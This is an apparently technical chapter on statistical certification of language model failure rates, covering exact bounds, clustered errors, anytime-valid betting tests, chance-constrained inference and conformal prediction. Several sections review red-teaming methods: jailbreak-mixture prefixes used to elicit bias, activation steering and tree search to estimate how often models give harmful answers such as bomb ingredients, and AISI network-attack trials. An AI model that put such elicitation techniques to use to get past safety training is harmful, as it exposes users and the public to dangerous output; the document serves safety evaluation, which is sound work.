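With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval is almost the same as the exact bound. After n clean answers, the posterior probability that the violation rate exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, so 298 clean answers suffice where the exact rule requires 299. Unlike δ, this is the probability that the particular system tested is bad, but only for someone whose beliefs match the prior. The uniform prior assigns a 99% probability to violation rates above 1% before the test begins. A buyer who thinks most submitted systems are good, or that vendors submit only the ones that look good, would start from a different prior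 and get a different posterior probability.

Splitting a benchmark into subjects leaves a small sample for each one, even when the total is large. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which had around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. Many benchmarks of advanced skills are small because good questions are expensive. Annotating the 510 legal contracts in CUAD cost an estimated $2 million.

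#### Questions that come in groups

Related questions, like one question asked ten times, can carry less information than independent ones. The usual remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where y is the result for one question, ȳ is the average result, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group.

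Suppose the hospital asks ten questions about each of 30 drugs, and the model gets every question about three of the drugs wrong and everything else right. The violation rate is 10%. The ordinary standard error is 1.7 percentage points, while the standard error clustered by drug is 5.5 points, the same as for 30 independent questions. Clustering therefore widens the 95% error bar from ±3.4 points to ±10.7, which extends below zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither ordinary nor clustered error bars had correct coverage when the dataset was small.

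The correction does not help when the test finds no errors, because each yᵢ then equals ȳ and both terms are zero. Counting drugs instead of questions is safer for a certificate. The hospital can sample drugs at random, in proportion to how often staff ask about them, and draw one question about each. It then needs 299 independent draws, all answered correctly. If it asks ten questions per draw, it can record a 1 whenever any of the ten answers is wrong and apply the exact bound to those indicators. This bounds the share of draws with at least one error, which is never smaller than the average violation rate.

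### Ten attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported results from very small samples. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the model. The event of interest here is the model's success, because the skill is dangerous.

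The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 7–65% for the first result and 26–88% for the second. The normal approximation gives 2–58% and 30–90%.

Although the newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often, these 20 attempts alone don't establish that it is more capable. The intervals for the two success rates overlap heavily. If both versions had the same success rate, and the 20 attempts included nine successes in total, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time by chance. To detect a true difference between 30% and 60% with 80% probability, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, AISI would need about 42 attempts for each version. It may have good evidence of progress from other tests.

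The intervals cover the randomness between attempts on this one network, treating the ten attempts as independent runs of the same model under the same conditions. They do not cover variation between networks, because AISI tested only one. In the terms used for the dose table, it measured R(x) for a single x. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts here might succeed in none or all of its attempts on a network with different software. To make a claim about company networks in general, AISI would have to draw networks at random from some population. Ten attempts on each of 30 networks would then form 30 groups of ten, which raises the problem described above.

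Small samples like this one are more informative about danger than about safety. Even at the lower limit of 7% for the first result, an attacker who can try ten times has a 50% chance of at least one success, so three successes are already strong evidence that the model can do serious damage on this network. If the model had failed all ten times, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate would still have been 26%.

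### Certificates for prompts generated by a program

A hospital can never be sure that its test notes are a random sample of future notes. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the input distribution themselves as a program that generates random prompts, which makes the sample i.i.d. by construction.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certified models for bias with a framework called LLMCert-B, which measures whether a model's answers change for the worse when only the demographic group in the prompt changes. They turned each of 250 partial sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset into two prompts, one about a man and one about a woman. They also used 48 statements of racial stereotypes from the DecodingTrust dataset. For each sentence or statement, LLMCert-B draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the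 set built from it. The model answers each prompt separately, and a bias detector compares the answers and returns 0 or 1 for the whole set. After 50 prefixes, LLMCert-B computes a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

The prefixes came from three distributions:

- random sequences of tokens, the word-pieces from which a model builds text
- mixtures of known *jailbreaks*, instructions written to get past a model's safety training, with some tokens changed at random
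- a known jailbreak with random noise added to its internal numerical representation, which requires access to the model's weights

The table gives the averages of the lower and upper bounds over the 250 BOLD starting points, with the simpler test scores for comparison.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Bounds, random tokens | Bounds, jailbreak mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
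| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

These models are old now, but the GPT-4 row still shows that sampling from a distribution can reveal a weakness that fixed tests miss. GPT-4 was almost never biased without a prefix or with the original jailbreak, but it was biased more often with the mixtures.

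Even the best possible two-sided interval from 50 samples, 93–100%, is compatible with bias in up to 7% of cases. This interval results when the detector finds no bias in any sample, and its lower limit is 0.025^(1/50). The framework certifies each starting point separately, which helps find the bad ones but requires a new sample for each. A certificate for the average over all 250 starting points could pool 12,500 results. If none of them showed bias, the one-sided upper bound on the average rate of bias would be about 0.024%. Pooling is valid even though the rates differ between starting points, because for a given average rate, finding no bias is most probable when all the rates are equal.

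The artificial distribution of random tokens includes every jailbreak of the chosen length but gives each a negligible probability, so a model could fail on all of them and still score 93–100%. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their specifications as covering average behaviour, not the worst case. Refusals also count as unbiased, and several of the good scores, including those of Claude and the Llama models, came partly from refusals. The scores also depend on the bias detector, which agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases.

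### Failures too rare for a random sample

Certifying a failure rate below one in a million with the zero-failure rule requires 3 million graded answers. Large services answer billions of prompts a day, so even that rate would still mean thousands of failures a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from far fewer answers. These methods replace some of the sampling with, for example, access to the model's internal probabilities or an assumption about unseen failures.

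#### Sampling where failures are likely

An evaluator can test more often where the model seems likely to fail. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tried several such schemes on DistilBERT, a small model used to classify reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset, where the model's true error rate was 7.8%, 200 random tests found about 17 errors on average. One scheme that favoured reviews the model classified with low confidence found 85.

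Dividing 85 errors by 200 tests gives an error rate of 43%, which doesn't account for the biased selection. To correct for this, the evaluator has to give less weight to the reviews that the scheme was more likely to select. The weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In these experiments, simple random sampling was among the most accurate methods for estimating the overall error rate, so the targeted schemes were mainly useful for finding errors to fix.

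Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same principle, called *importance sampling*, to the answers a model gives to one fixed prompt. They first recorded Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 313 harmful requests, one answer per request, with the randomness switched off. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. A certificate based on the first kind of test would not apply to the model as people use it with the randomness on, because that is a different system.

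Drawing 10,000 answers for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the method samples from an altered, less safe version of the model instead. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations associated with harmful behaviour and push the activations along it. They then weight each harmful answer by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would produce the answer and q is the probability that the altered one would. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports that the method can estimate probabilities of this size from about 500 samples.

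These estimates have no stated error probability. The main obstacle to turning them into certificates is the weights, because Hoeffding's bound requires a known maximum for each term in the average, and the maximum of the weight p/q can be very large. One refinement in the paper mixes some of the original model's probabilities into each step. An equal mix limits the weight to 2 per token, so the weight of a 100-token answer can still be as high as 2¹⁰⁰. If the altered model never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally produces, the estimate will be too low, and the data will not show the error.

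The evidence that the estimates are right is also weakest where they matter most, when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues compared the estimates with the frequency of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary answers to each prompt. If only one of the 10,000 is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so a match with the observed frequency is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The comparison also left out prompts that had no harmful answers among the 10,000.

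Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. The researchers had a second model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but for one of its paraphrases it was 28%.

#### Adding up harmful branches

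*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) gives a firm bound without randomly sampling answers. The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a partial answer, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0.001, the second 0.2 and the third 0.5, the probability that the model begins its answer with these three tokens is 0.0001.

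The algorithm builds a small part of this tree:

1. It picks the partial answer that looks most promising, using a score that combines the answer's probability with how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful text.
2. It looks up the most probable next tokens, for example the top ten, and adds each resulting partial answer to the tree.
3. An oracle, which is the judge in this setting, checks each new partial answer. If it is already harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total and doesn't extend it further.
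4. When half of the computing budget is gone, the algorithm uses the rest to extend promising partial answers with the single most probable token at each step.

The running total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because the algorithm never counts an answer twice and any harmful answers it missed could only increase the total. It avoids double counting by not extending a branch it has already counted. The bound holds however bad the scoring rule in the first step is, since a poor rule only finds fewer harmful branches. The bound has no δ because it doesn't depend on a random sample of the model's answers.

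In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for bomb-making ingredients and allowed each method to generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 produced no harmful answers, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval was 0 to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, about one in 2.4 million. For a differently worded request to another model, Phi-4, the tree search gave a lower bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, while sampling gave an upper bound of 26%.

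A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can show that a system breaks a requirement. If the operator tolerates at most one harmful answer in 10 million for this prompt, the Llama result proves that the model fails. But no lower bound, however small, can show that a system meets a requirement, because the unexplored part of the tree may contain more harmful answers. In the Llama experiment, the true probability could be anywhere between one in 2.4 million and 5.2%, and even the upper figure comes from sampling.

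In principle, the evaluator could also use the same tree to get an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of complete answers known to be harmless and subtracting the total from 1. To certify a bound of one in a million this way, the search would have to find harmless answers that account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. That is feasible if the model nearly always gives one of a few short answers, but for ordinary prose the probability is spread over far too many different answers.

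A positive lower bound also has to be compared with a tolerance before it counts as evidence of danger. Without a cut-off such as "top ten", a model at a temperature above zero gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so harmful answers are known to be possible before any testing. If the true rate for the Phi-4 request were equal to its bound, a service receiving that exact request a billion times a day would give a harmful answer about once every 120 years on average.

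Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next. That is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but it wouldn't work for a hospital that accepts an answer in which the model states a wrong dose and then corrects it. In the experiment above, the oracle checked only for a few chemical names, so "harmful" there means that one of those names appeared.

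#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be when a service receives many more prompts than anyone tested. They use R(x), the probability that prompt x produces a bad answer, which can be tiny but measurable even when no bad answer has appeared. They convert R(x) to a score, −ln(−ln R(x)), which rises with R(x). For the ten highest-scoring prompts, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above each score, then extend the line to forecast the scores of rarer prompts.

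The straight line means that −ln R shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has R = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has R = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln R has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 6.1 and then 4.1, which correspond to a forecast R of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

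The extra assumption is that the line continues beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel shape. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a particular model's tail has this shape, or that ten prompts out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for it to appear. The researchers also assume that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution.

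The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests generated for each substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these requests and was compared with the worst of up to 90,000 others. For the main measure, the probability of one specific harmful answer, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

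That accuracy is enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, which a random sample of the same size would often fail to reveal. However, the method does not certify the system, because Jones and colleagues provide no uncertainty estimates and list them as future work. They also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, while real services can be millions of times larger.

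The hospital's drug questions show how the assumption can fail. Suppose staff ask about one discontinued drug once in 20,000 questions, and the model always gives a dangerous answer. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of containing no question about that drug. The ten highest scores then come from other questions, and the line through them doesn't reflect this failure. The exact bound still covers it. If all 1,000 answers were clean, the bound limits the violation rate to 0.3%, and the drug adds only 0.005 percentage points to the actual rate. But that limit still allows 30 serious errors a month in the hospital's 10,000 questions.

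## Certifying a single prompt while answers are drawn

A certificate for the hospital's notes in general gives little information about the note a nurse has just submitted. To check the per-prompt constraint R(x) ≤ ε for that note, the system can ask the model for the same entry many times and have a judge mark each answer. The system could recompute the upper bound after each answer and stop as soon as it falls to ε, but the bound must then remain valid under repeated checking.

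### Why repeated checking breaks a fixed-sample bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds only if n is fixed beforehand, as the hospital's switch from the 299-answer plan to the 473-answer plan showed. If the hospital also tries the 628-answer plan, the chance of certifying a system at the 1% limit rises to 9.3%.

The chance of wrongly certifying a note grows with the number of checks. Suppose ε = 40% and the system computes the one-sided 95% bound after every answer, up to 40 answers. It certifies after 6 answers with no violations, 10 with one, 14 with two, and so on up to 39 with ten. For a note whose violation rate is just above 40%, each of these checks alone has a chance below 5% of certifying it, but the chance that at least one does is 14%.

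Without a cap on the number of answers, the protection disappears. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (Balsubramani, 2026) illustrates why with a running tally of heads minus tails for a fair coin. After n tosses the tally is typically about √n in size, but in the long run it keeps returning to values near √(2n ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. A fixed-sample bound allows only for a fixed multiple, about 1.645 standard errors at 95% confidence. If the true rate is close enough above the limit, an evaluator who keeps drawing answers is therefore almost certain to certify it at some point.

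A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each n, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, it differs from a series of ordinary bounds in where "for every n" stands:

ordinary bounds: for every n, P( R(x) ≤ uₙ ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: P( R(x) ≤ uₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first line allows a different 5% of runs to go wrong at each n, and over many checks these can add up to most runs. The second allows only 5% of runs to ever go wrong. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the second line is equivalent to a bound that is correct with probability 1 − δ no matter how the evaluator chooses when to stop. Such a bound is *anytime-valid*. It has to be wider than an ordinary bound, but they found that it can stay less than twice as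 wide even when the sample grows from small to very large.

### Betting against a bad prompt

Betting offers a simple way to build anytime-valid tests. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, never betting more than they have. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so the more money the gambler makes, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

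To certify a note, the gambler bets against the claim that R(x) is at least ε. Before each answer, the gambler names a rate q below ε. A clean answer multiplies the wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and a violation multiplies it by q/ε. If R(x) equals ε, the average multiplier is

(1 − ε) × (1 − q)/(1 − ε) + ε × q/ε = 1,

so the game is fair. If R(x) is higher, the gambler loses money on average. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The argument is short. A gambler who plans to stop on reaching 1/δ has an expected final wealth of at most 1, and someone with an expected wealth of 1 can't hold 20 more than 5% of the time. At δ = 5%, the system can therefore certify the note as soon as the wealth reaches 20, whenever that happens.

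With q = 0, the gambler stakes everything on each answer being clean. The wealth after n clean answers is 1/(1 − ε)ⁿ, which reaches 1/δ exactly when (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. This is the zero-failure rule from the previous section, so 299 clean answers still certify a 1% tolerance. But a single violation reduces the wealth to zero, and the system can then never certify that note, however many clean answers follow. A gambler who sets q = 0.2% needs 373 clean answers instead of 299, but a violation only divides the wealth by five, and 200 more clean answers make up the loss.

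The best q depends on the true rate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which uses this kind of test to certify classifiers, notes that a gambler who knew the true rate should bet according to it. This strategy, the Kelly criterion, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Maximising expected wealth instead would mean staking everything on one outcome. In practice, the gambler can estimate the rate from earlier answers and adjust q as the test proceeds. The test stays valid as long as the gambler chooses each bet before seeing the answer.

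To show that a note fails the constraint, a second gambler bets in the other direction, with q above ε. Each gambler can use the full δ, because only one of the two verdicts can be false for any given note.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1. They run a separate game against every possible value of the mean and keep the values against which the gambler's wealth has not reached 1/δ. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's or Bernstein's bounds. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) presents improved bets for samples of a fixed size.

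### Chance-constrained inference

Chance-constrained inference applies an anytime-valid bound to one prompt at the moment a user submits it. Mohandas published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, after a preprint in February. In the preprint, the procedure takes a prompt x, a tolerance ε, an error probability δ and a maximum number of draws, and works as follows:

1. The model generates a new answer to x.
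2. A judge records a 1 if the answer is a violation and a 0 if not.
3. The system computes the share of violations so far, R̂ₙ, and a radius rₙ = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).
4. If R̂ₙ + rₙ ≤ ε, the system declares the prompt *feasible* and stops. If R̂ₙ − rₙ > ε, it declares the prompt *infeasible* and stops.
5. Otherwise it returns to step 1, and if it reaches the maximum number of draws it declares the prompt *undecided*.

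If the verdict is feasible, the system generates one more answer and gives it to the user. For the other two verdicts, it abstains. Mohandas treats abstention as a correct result because the method is meant to decide whether the model can answer this prompt reliably enough, which doesn't require a precise estimate of R(x).

The experiment used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B through a commercial service. Some questions were short and factual, and others required several steps. They were inspired by two public collections, NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA. Mohandas sorted them into easy, medium and hard. The hard questions were underspecified or had no available answer, such as those about future events. The judge was an automatic verifier. The tolerance was 40%, δ was 5%, and the system could draw at most 40 answers per question.

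| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Undecided | Average draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.1 |

None of the answers the system returned was a violation. Mohandas compared the method with two common rules for deciding when to answer. One accepts answers the model gives with high confidence, and the other accepts answers that stay the same when the model repeats the task. The paper reports that both rules answered every question, with violation rates of 31% and 28%. Both rates are below the 40% tolerance, so they don't show that either rule broke the requirement, although some questions could have rates far above the average.

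The method's own zero is an observation about the particular answers returned. The paper's claim that it follows "by construction" is wrong, because a feasible verdict at ε = 40% allows the next answer to be wrong up to 40% of the time, and the judge has not checked that answer when the user receives it.

### What the radius can certify in 40 draws

If all 40 answers are clean, R̂ₙ is zero and the radius is √(ln(252.9)/80), or 0.263, so the experiment could not have certified any tolerance below about 26%. The radius comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is loose when violations are rare. This is an even bigger problem here because the system must generate and judge the answers while the user waits. At ε = 1%, the bound requires about 32,300 clean answers to one prompt.

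The table compares how many clean answers different anytime-valid rules need at δ = 5%. The cautious gambler sets q to a fifth of ε.

| Rule | ε = 40% | ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet everything (q = 0) | 6 | 299 |
| Cautious bet (q = ε/5) | 8 | 373 |
| Radius in Mohandas | 17 | about 32,300 |
| Closed formula in Howard and colleagues | 24 | about 45,400 |

Howard and colleagues recommend their closed formula only when the user needs something that simple. In their 1,000 simulations of up to 100,000 observations each, the Hoeffding-type sequence was far too wide when the event had a true rate of 1%, and a sequence designed for zeros and ones did much better.

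The possibility that the judge is noisy doesn't justify the extra draws that Hoeffding's bound requires. Mohandas defends the bound on the grounds that noise would make bounds that use the variance unreliable, but a noisy judge still records zeros and ones, and the betting test is exact for such data. Noise does change what the result means, because both the test and Hoeffding's bound then measure how often the judge flags an answer.

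The sample sizes in the experiment are also inconsistent with the formula. Even if every answer is clean, the system can declare a question feasible only once rₙ ≤ 0.4. The radius rₙ is 0.407 at n = 16 and 0.395 at n = 17, so this takes at least 17 draws. Yet the paper reports an average of 9.3 draws for the easy questions, all of which were declared feasible. Declaring a question infeasible requires rₙ < 0.6 even if every answer is a violation, which takes at least 7 draws, but the reported average for the hard questions is 6.1. Only the medium group's average is possible, since half its questions need at least 17 draws and the other half at least 7, for an average of at least 12.

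A test can legitimately stop early. A gambler who bets everything can certify an easy question after six clean answers, and reject a hard one after four violations in a row, because 2.5⁴ is about 39 and exceeds 20. Averages of 9.3 and 6.1 would be plausible under such a rule. But the preprint doesn't describe one, so either the experiment used a rule other than the published one or the averages are wrong. Either way, the results are not evidence about how the published procedure performs.

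### Whether the radius holds for every n

Mohandas presents the radius as a "stitched" bound and credits Howard and colleagues, but it differs from theirs. For zeros and ones, their two-sided formula becomes

0.85 √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n ).

This is half the published radius, because the published version is for observations that vary up to twice as widely. At n = 40 and δ = 5%, the halved radius is 0.310, compared with 0.263 for Mohandas.

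The difference matters because stitching divides δ between stretches of time. Howard and colleagues split the sample into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, for example, and give each stretch a share of δ. The shares total at most δ. In their formula, the share of stretch k is proportional to 1/k^1.4, which makes the sum of the shares finite.

With the radius from Mohandas, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the two-sided error probability at sample size n by δ/log₂(2n). This is δ at the first draw, δ/2 at the second, δ/3 at the fourth and δ/4 at the eighth. Even with only one check per doubling of n, these bounds add up to δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the usual proof fails.

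The claim is also false in at least one case. Balsubramani gives the condition under which a random walk crosses the boundary √(2n h(n)) infinitely often, where h(n) is ln ln n + c ln ln ln n plus a constant. This happens with probability 1 if and only if c is at most 3/2. For a prompt with a violation rate of exactly 50%, the radius from Mohandas corresponds to c = 0, so the observed share of violations will leave the interval infinitely often. This contradicts the preprint's theorem that the share stays inside for all n with probability 95%.

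This flaw does no harm within 40 draws, however. With ε = 40%, the rule can declare a question feasible after 17 draws without a violation, 22 with one, 27 with two, 31 with three, 35 with four, or 39 with five. If the true rate is just above 40%, the probabilities of these events add up to about 0.1%, far below the permitted 5%. The radius is therefore much wider than the experiment requires, though still too narrow to justify the claim about every n. A wealth test would solve both problems, since Ville's inequality bounds the error probability over the whole run and the test needs fewer answers.

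### False certificates among certified prompts

As with the laboratory that tested 1,000 systems, δ does not limit the share of certificates that are false. Suppose a system receives 10,000 prompts, of which only 100 are feasible, and all 100 pass the test. Each of the 9,900 infeasible prompts passes with probability 5%, so about 495 of them also pass. About 83% of the 595 certified prompts are therefore infeasible.

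One lemma in the preprint appears to rule this out. According to the lemma, given a feasible verdict, the returned answer is a violation with probability at most ε. But the proof assumes that the confidence bounds are correct, and they are incorrect whenever an infeasible prompt passes. If a prompt with a 60% violation rate passes by luck, the next answer is a violation with probability 60%. The correct statement is that an infeasible prompt receives a feasible verdict with probability at most δ.

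The 83% is a worst case because it assumes that every infeasible prompt passes 5% of the time, which happens only when the violation rate is close to the limit. With ε = 40% and the six-answer rule, a prompt with a 41% violation rate passes 4.2% of the time, but certifying it does little harm. A prompt with a 60% rate passes only 0.4% of the time, since the probability of six clean answers in a row is 0.4⁶. If all 9,900 infeasible prompts had a 60% rate, about 41 would pass and make up 29% of the certificates. Most of the harm comes from prompts whose violation rates are high enough to matter but low enough that many of them pass.

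An operator can compensate by lowering δ. To keep false certificates below 5% of the total in this example, δ has to be about 0.05%. That takes 15 clean answers at ε = 40% instead of six, which is fairly few extra answers. Choosing δ is difficult, though, because the operator rarely knows what share of prompts is feasible. Statisticians have methods for controlling the share of false findings directly, and Howard and colleagues mention work that uses confidence sequences when testing many hypotheses.

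### Independence of repeated answers

The guarantee also requires the answers to be independent draws for the given prompt. Mohandas warns that this condition can fail when the service generates answers deterministically, uses a very low temperature, or shares stored intermediate results between requests.

Determinism is the least worrying of these. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, both in the test and in use, one judged answer is enough. Drawing 17 is unnecessary, but the verdict is still right. A hidden factor that stays the same during the test and changes afterwards is more dangerous. Suppose the system looks up a reference document before answering, finds the correct edition half the time, and reuses the same document for every draw in a test. All the answers are then clean in half of the tests and wrong in the other half. The violation rate over fresh lookups is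 50%, yet the prompt is declared feasible in half of the tests.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the chance of a violation on the next answer, given all the earlier ones, stay the same throughout, which is a weaker condition than independence. A shared document breaks this condition too, because after one clean answer the next is almost certain to be clean.

Mohandas suggests restoring independence by clearing the stored results between draws, sampling at a higher temperature or randomising the prompt. Clearing the stored results solves the document problem if it also forces a new lookup. Changing the temperature or the prompt produces a different system or input, and the certificate then covers the new one instead of the original. Angell and colleagues found that even a paraphrase can greatly change the violation rate. The returned answer must therefore come from the same procedure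 as the tested answers.

### Using the judge as a filter

Chance-constrained inference needs a judge that can assess every answer while the user waits. If such a judge exists and is reliable, the system could show the user an answer that the judge has approved. It always has one when it reaches a feasible verdict, because the verdict can only follow an answer without a violation; a violation raises R̂ₙ by more than the radius shrinks. Yet the system discards that answer and shows the user a different, unchecked one.

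With a perfect judge, filtering returns no violations, and it remains better for most prompts when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of attempts at some prompt, and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, of the answers that pass the judge are wrong, and the system needs 1.2 draws on average to find one that passes. At ε = 40%, the procedure in the preprint would judge at least 17 answers and then return one with a 10% chance of being wrong.

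Filtering works badly on prompts that the model usually answers wrongly. Suppose a note omits the dose, so the model guesses and is wrong 95% of the time. The same judge passes 14% of the answers, and 68% of those are wrong, so a system that keeps drawing until an answer passes will usually give the nurse a wrong dose. But the judge rejects 86% of the draws, and the system could use a test on that rejection rate to decide when to abstain. A sensible design would therefore use repeated draws to detect bad prompts and return only answers that the judge approved. *SAFER* similarly combines sampling, filtering and abstention, but it sets its thresholds from labelled examples across many prompts. Bounding the errors that still get through requires the judge's error rates.

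A per-prompt certificate without a filter makes more sense when the judge is too slow or expensive for everyday use. Even then, if staff keep asking exactly the same question, the hospital can store one approved answer and reuse it. The certificate is most useful when every answer has to be new, or when the evaluator is studying the model and has no answer to deliver. For instance, a safety tester might want to know whether a model complies with one dangerous request more than 1% of the time. If four of the first ten answers complied, a gambler betting on a 10% rate would multiply their wealth by 10⁴ × (0.9/0.99)⁶, or about 5,600. The tester could then stop, with strong evidence that the model complies more than 1% of the time.

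## Setting the rule for when the model answers

In everyday use, no pharmacist checks each answer before the nurse sees it, so the system has to decide whether to answer from its own signals. It usually relies on a confidence score, such as the probability the model gives its answer or the agreement among ten repeated answers. A score of 0.8 has no reliable meaning until someone compares scores with outcomes. The hospital can do that with a *calibration set*, a few hundred notes labelled by a pharmacist and not used in training. It then uses those notes to choose a threshold score for answering, and the method it uses determines what it can guarantee.

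### The 91st score out of 100

Suppose the model has to give each note one of 50 diagnosis codes. *Split conformal prediction* returns a list of codes, long enough to include the right one for a chosen share of notes. With 100 calibration notes and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration note, the hospital computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right code. A high score means the model did badly.
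2. It sorts the 100 scores and takes the 91st smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new note, the system lists every code whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 91st score is 0.93, the system lists every code that the model gives a probability of at least 7%. The list may contain one code for a clear note and six for an ambiguous one.

The derivation needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 101 notes (the 100 calibration notes and the new one) is equally probable. If no two scores are equal, the score for the new note's right code, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The list contains the right code exactly when that rank is 91 or lower, which has probability 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest calibration score as the threshold would give 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. In general, the threshold is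 the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad model produces long lists.

The 90.1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over notes. The hospital has only one calibration set, so its true coverage (the share of future notes whose list contains the right code) may be higher or lower. For i.i.d. notes with continuous scores, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, here 91 and 10. Its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About nine in ten calibration sets give coverage between 85% and 94.5%, and 45% give less than the 90% the hospital asked for. With 1,000 calibration notes, the range narrows to roughly 88.5–91.5%, but nearly half of the calibration sets still give less than 90%.

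For a tolerance of 1%, 99 notes are enough, with the largest score as the threshold. The hospital needs 200 fewer labels than the 299 clean answers that a 1% certificate takes at δ = 5%. But the guarantee is much weaker, because the chance that 99 notes leave the true miss rate above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%.

### Limiting an average loss

A list of codes either contains the right one or doesn't. Other outputs can be partly right. Suppose the model extracts all the drugs mentioned in a note, gives each a confidence, and keeps those above a threshold. The loss could be the share of the patient's drugs missing from the result, which lies between 0 and 1. *Conformal risk control* extends the ranking argument to such losses. It picks the strictest threshold for which

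(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

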